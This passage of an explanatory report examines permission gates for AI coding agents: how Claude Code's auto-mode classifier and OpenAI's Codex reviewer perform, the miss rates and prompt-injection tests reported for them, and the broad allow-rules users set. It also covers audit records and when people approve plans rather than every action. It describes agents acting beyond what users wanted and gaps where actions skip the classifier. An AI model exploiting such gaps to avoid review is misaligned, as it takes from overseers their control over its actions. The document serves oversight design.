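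*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests that left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

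Ji and colleagues point out that they chose a much harder set of tasks, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version and did not measure how people would have done. But when a request is unclear, the user has an advantage over any classifier. Nair, for example, knows which old files she meant, even if she forgot to specify them.

Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its attacks worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against Codex with its automated reviewer. However, only 0.09% worked against Claude models with the permission checks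 turned off, so the result is mostly evidence about the models themselves, because the classifier had hardly any successful attacks left to stop.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to install. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode in a small number of trials that August, and argues that only isolating the agent is a real boundary.

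OpenAI's own figures are similar to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. They did not test people on the same cases. They caution that attackers can mislead the reviewer and that it never checks actions inside the sandbox, the restricted area where an agent may work freely.

### How users widen their own permissions

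In manual mode, users often approve some actions individually and exempt the rest from review. A user who is tired of prompts can create an allow-rule, which approves every future command that fits a pattern. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

Many of these rules are far broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A Python script can delete files, send data or run other commands, so allowing Python is like letting the purchasing agent create new payment cards. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed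 every Python command.

Other users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Each of these choices is a standing authorisation. The person who wants the task finished gives it, usually without a written reason or an expiry date. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

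Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. If Nair once allowed all Python commands and now switches from auto mode to manual mode to be careful with a live system, neither she nor the classifier will check those commands before they run. She should delete the old rule before she switches.

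For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others, so awareness of the risks may not be enough to prevent it. The answers were self-reported, though few people have a reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, and the sample was not representative.

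### What a person still authorises

In auto mode, Nair doesn't approve each command, but people still decide whether the classifier may act as approver, which rules it applies, what it must always deny, and who may use the mode. These decisions can affect thousands of actions, so they deserve at least as much care as approving the 8,000-share limit.

Perhaps nobody at the firm made these choices deliberately. If Nair starts Claude Code without choosing a mode, it starts in auto mode, Anthropic's default. In manual mode, a prompt can also offer an option that approves a command and switches to auto mode in one click, which changes who approves actions for the rest of the session.

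As with a tuned limit, the classifier can also change after the approval, so an approval from August may not cover the system running in December. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it, and the documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual model. Because the rules are written in prose, a new model may apply the same sentence differently. The built-in rules also change between releases, and a firm that keeps them inherits every change. A firm that writes its own list without the marker that includes the defaults loses the built-in rules for that list. For the always-denied list, that would remove the ban on sending data outside the firm.

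To trace an action back to a human decision, the record needs entries like these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Force-push the branch containing the repair |
| Decision | Allowed by the classifier, 2 December 2026, 14:20:07 New York time |
| Rule and permission | Soft block on force-pushing; cleared by Priya Nair's message of 14:19, which named the branch |
| Classifier | Claude Sonnet 5, in Claude Code 2.1.322 |
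| Rule set | Version 6 of the firm's rules, with a saved copy of every rule in force, including Anthropic's |
| Always-denied list | Anthropic's default, plus any change to the file of trading limits |
| Mode enabled by | Ruth Pell, chief risk officer, who pinned auto mode for IT on 16 November 2026 |

The permission entry matters because misread permission caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. An investigator can read Nair's message and judge whether it covered the action. Edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so putting limits-file changes on the always-denied list would not by itself stop them there. A fixed deny rule, together with Holt's review, would be a better safeguard.

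Claude Code can print the rules in force, and it lists recently denied actions with the rule each one matched. The firm also has to record what the classifier allowed, because any harmful action that got through will be among the approvals. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, the local log may not name the classifier's model, so the firm may have to ask Anthropic which model was used. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default. It also lets a user approve a denied action for one retry and records that approval, although the reviewer can still refuse the action.

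### Plans and irreversible actions, or every action

Firms can require human approval for every action or only for plans and irreversible actions. One reason to choose the narrower requirement is that people have limited attention. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The automated reviewer denied seven, and only three ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. At 30 seconds each, a person would need six hours to read 720 requests but 90 seconds to read three, and would be much more likely to read the three properly.

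A plan is also something people can judge. Nair can tell whether "repair the fault, run the tests, leave the limits alone" is what she wants, even if she would struggle to understand the fortieth shell command. Experienced users already seem to work this way. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a commentary on Anthropic's research, reports that fully automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users.

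The case for having a person approve every action is strongest when that person is careful and has few actions to check. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every command. A plan can also be too vague to cover the actions that follow, since approving "remove old files" does not specify which files. A shared classifier makes the same mistakes for every customer, so an attacker who finds a way past it can try the same method on all of them, whereas individual reviewers differ in what they notice.

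Reserving approval for irreversible actions also requires identifying them. If the classifier does this, it determines when a person is involved, and no person reviews an action it misclassifies as harmless. Fixed ask rules are safer for the cases a firm can list in advance, such as putting code into live trading or deleting a database. Wu and colleagues found support for this approach among developers. In more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy, developers wanted agents whose actions people can limit, observe or reverse.

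For ordinary coding, it is probably better for people to approve plans and irreversible actions while a classifier checks the rest inside a sandbox. Approving every action still makes sense for a short session on the live trading system, where Nair may have only five commands to check and any of them could be costly.

A firm can also measure whether its approvals work by occasionally planting a prompt that looks dangerous but does nothing when somebody approves it. If staff refuse only five of 40 such prompts, the firm should not count their approval as a safeguard for other actions.
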